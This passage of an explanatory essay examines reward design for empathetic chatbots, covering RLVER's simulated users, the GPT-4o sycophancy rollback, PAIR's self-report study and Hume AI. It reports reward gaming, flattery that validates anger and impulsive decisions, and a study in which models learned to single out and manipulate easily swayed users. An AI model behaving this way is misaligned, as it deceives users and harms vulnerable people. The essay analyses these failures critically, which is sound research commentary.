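| Approach | Dana wants to hear she is not at fault | Dana wants a critical analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | +8 per reply, reward 0.72 | −4 per reply, reward 0.24 |
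| Bad news and a plan | −6 per reply, reward 0.16 | +7 per reply, reward 0.68 |

Both Danas have the same deadlines and manager, and the same chance in March, but for the first Dana, comfort earns more than four times as much reward as the plan. The conversation ends long before March, so the reward can't include what happens then.

Wang and colleagues argue that their method resists gaming, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. One reason they give is that simulated users with varied wishes cannot all be pleased in the same way. The example supports this. If both Danas are equally common, a model that always comforts gets an average reward of 0.48, and one that always gives bad news gets 0.42. But a model that can tell the two apart gets 0.70, by giving the plan to the Dana who wants it and absolving the one who does not. Varied users therefore discourage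 a model from flattering everyone, but still reward it for recognising who wants to be flattered.

The researchers also point out that the simulator explains its scores, unlike a neural network that has learned to output a reward. The explanations could help a reader find out why a reply did well, but they don't stop the model in training from exploiting a mistake that nobody has noticed. The researchers' remaining evidence is that the gains did not come simply from longer replies, which rules out one well-known shortcut.

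Comfort is sometimes the right answer. Dana's manager may have been unfair, and she may not be ready to make a plan on the evening she hears the news. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* argues that the same person may need reassurance first, then understanding, and practical guidance only later. *RLVER*, however, gives each simulated user one wish for the whole conversation. A designer could continue Dana's story until March and ask her again, but the score would then depend on the simulator's guesses about her career as well as her mood.

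### Easy and difficult users

Training results also depend on how easily the simulated user is pleased. Wang and colleagues built a second version of the simulator that revealed less and responded well only when a reply addressed its hidden wish. It accepted 33.1 per cent of supportive strategies, compared with 52.4 per cent for the original. Training with this harder user lowered the best model's score from 79.2 to 66.4. For the model without written thoughts, it fell from 61.7 to 19.8.

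Models trained with the easier users did better even when the researchers tested them on the harder ones (59.6 against 44.7), probably because a weak model learns little from users who reject nearly everything. But easy users can be useful for training and still behave unlike real people in trouble. *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (2026) warns that simulated users often explain themselves clearly and accept support within a few turns, which can make a system look better than it is.

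Wei and colleagues, who work at Alibaba and two Chinese universities, keep the emotion reward but change which users the model practises with. They vary how readily a user reveals things (three levels), how strongly the user expresses distress (two levels) and how far the user trusts the model (four levels), which gives 24 combinations. If the model succeeds with a given combination in a share p of conversations, the practice value of that combination is mainly:

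practice value = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

A kind of user that the model satisfies half the time has a value of 1, and one it satisfies 90 per cent of the time has a value of 0.2. The model therefore practises most with users it is only beginning to satisfy. The researchers compared this with their own version of *RLVER*'s training, starting both from the newer Qwen3-8B:

| Training | SAGE score | Human rating (0 to 4) |
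|---|---|---|
| No emotion reward | 53.9 | 2.3 |
| As in *RLVER* | 72.0 | 3.0 |
| With adapted practice | 79.2 | 3.5 |

The human ratings are the best evidence here that training on emotion rewards does more than teach models to exploit one simulator's quirks. Three people rated conversations from 100 new scenarios without knowing which system had produced them, and they too preferred the trained models. However, they were rating how well a model had supported a simulated user, not reporting their own feelings.

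In one of the conversations, the *RLVER*-style model goes wrong. The simulated user is a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner calls her work a cute hobby. She wants recognition as an artist and help in thinking about what she expects from the relationship. The model agrees that her partner ignored her on purpose and joins in her hostility, and her score falls from 40 to 10. Agreement can thus lower the score when the user's hidden wish calls for something else, though the same reply might have scored well with a user who wanted an ally.

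Other developers have changed the reward itself. *EIBench* (2026) scores how upset the user is and the state of the relationship after each reply, and also rewards individual replies that improve these scores. This helps a model learn which of its replies made things worse. *Echo-N1* (2025) combines a reward for empathy with a reward for sounding human, both from language models trained as judges. *Kardia-R1* (2025) scores replies against written criteria, such as whether they fit the user's emotion and personality. These rewards contain more information than a single emotion score, but they still rely on a machine to judge what the user would have felt.

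### Training on real approval

Replacing the simulated user with real users would remove that guess. OpenAI did something close to this in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The model had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

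A thumbs-up comes from a real person and may be sincere, but it records only approval at that moment. If Dana wants to hear that she is not at fault, she could give a thumbs-up to the comforting reply and a thumbs-down to the plan. The simulator's score for her may even be accurate, in which case replacing the simulation with the real Dana would not fix the problem.

People's preference for flattery makes this worse. *PAIR*, which compared a conversational agent's estimates with users' own ratings, cites experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers made people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the model. Participants still preferred the flattering models and trusted them more. A developer who trained a model on these preferences would reinforce the flattery that caused the harm.

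Such training can also cause harm that does not show up in an average score. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on positive feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when these made up only 2 per cent of users, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The same skill earned 0.70 in the example with the two Danas. A company that checked only typical conversations would probably miss the manipulation.

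### Asking users how they feel

*PAIR* measured users' own feelings more carefully. The agent estimated a user's feelings from their account of an event, talked with them about it and then estimated their feelings again. Users rated their own feelings before and after the conversation, without seeing the agent's estimates. Nineteen people used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. They were between 18 and 33 years old, most knew AI well, and none was in psychological or psychiatric treatment, so the results may not apply to older or more troubled people.

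Working through an appraisal made the agent's estimates of valence slightly more accurate, and they correlated well with users' own ratings on the study's nine-point scale (0.68). Its estimates of arousal correlated much less closely (0.24). Even when the researchers reduced arousal to "high" or "low", the agent was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent expected by chance.

Part of the reason is that the agent worked only from text. Users could speak to it, but software transcribed their speech first, which discarded their tone of voice. One participant said there was a difference between venting and actually being angry, which the agent had missed. Another thought it took her emotions as "way too extreme" and began to soften her wording. If the agent had been learning from her messages, it would then have been learning from wording she had changed for it, much as people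 may change their expressions for a robot that learns from faces.

After each session, participants rated how well the agent had understood them. These ratings were almost unrelated to how accurate its numerical estimates were. Participants felt understood when the agent asked questions and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. A model rewarded for making people feel understood could therefore learn these habits without getting better at estimating what they feel.

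Participants' valence rose by about half a point per session on average, and by 1.34 points when they started out feeling bad. The study had no comparison group, so some of this rise may have come from natural recovery or from writing a problem down. Several people became attached to the agent. Four described it as a friend, and one said she missed talking to it on the fifteenth day. This attachment could be a sign of good support or of growing dependence, and a rise in valence at the end of a session can't be used to tell which.

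The size of *PAIR* helps explain why developers use simulations. *RLVER*'s training ran for at least 350 steps of 32 conversations each, or at least 11,200 conversations in total. All the sessions in *PAIR* would have covered only 34 steps. But a thousand real ratings would be enough to test a simulator. Researchers could give it each participant's persona and story, let it read the conversation, and compare its final score with the participant's own. In *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*, Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of emotional skill should include users' own reports of empathy, trust and helpfulness. They also warn that results from artificial scenarios may not generalise.

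### Hume AI's plan to optimise for well-being

Alan Cowen, whose studies found many more kinds of facial expression than Ekman's six, founded Hume AI to measure expressions in much finer detail and use them to improve people's lives. In his 2022 essay, *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, Cowen asks what people's days would be like if algorithms aimed at their well-being instead of the time they spend on an app. He imagines a news feed that treats anger as a sign that something is wrong, whereas Facebook's formula treated it as interest. He also wants chatbots to learn from an exasperated tone of voice that they have made a mistake.

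Hume AI rejects the two usual ways of simplifying emotion. It argues that research on six basic emotions covers only about 30 per cent of what people experience, and it considers valence and arousal even more reductive. Cowen writes that vocal expressions alone, including laughs and sighs, can convey at least 28 meanings. A system that could pick up these meanings might have detected that *PAIR*'s participant was only venting.

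Training an algorithm this way still requires a single number at the end. With 28 measures of expression, the simplest reward would be:

reward = w₁ × amusement + w₂ × relief + w₃ × anger + … (28 terms)

Somebody has to choose the weights or learn them from another measure of well-being, and this is as hard as it was with the robot car, which treated every happy face as +1. A negative weight on anger, for example, would discourage a chatbot from telling Dana about her deadlines. Adding dimensions still doesn't show what a feeling is about. A powerful system could also raise any such total by altering the people it measures, the flaw Hibbard conceded in his own plan.

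Cowen's essay sets out aims but does not report an algorithm that made people better off. The research he and his colleagues have published, such as the webcam study of reactions to 2,185 videos, supports the claim that expressions carry many kinds of information. It does not test whether optimising for expressions improves anyone's life.

Hume AI now describes its business as "the data and evaluation layer for emotionally intelligent voice AI". It offers speech datasets, benchmarks and human feedback to developers who want to know whether a voice sounds natural, useful and appropriate to the situation. Its stated principle is still that emotions should guide algorithms, but a voice can meet all of these standards while telling someone only what they want to hear.
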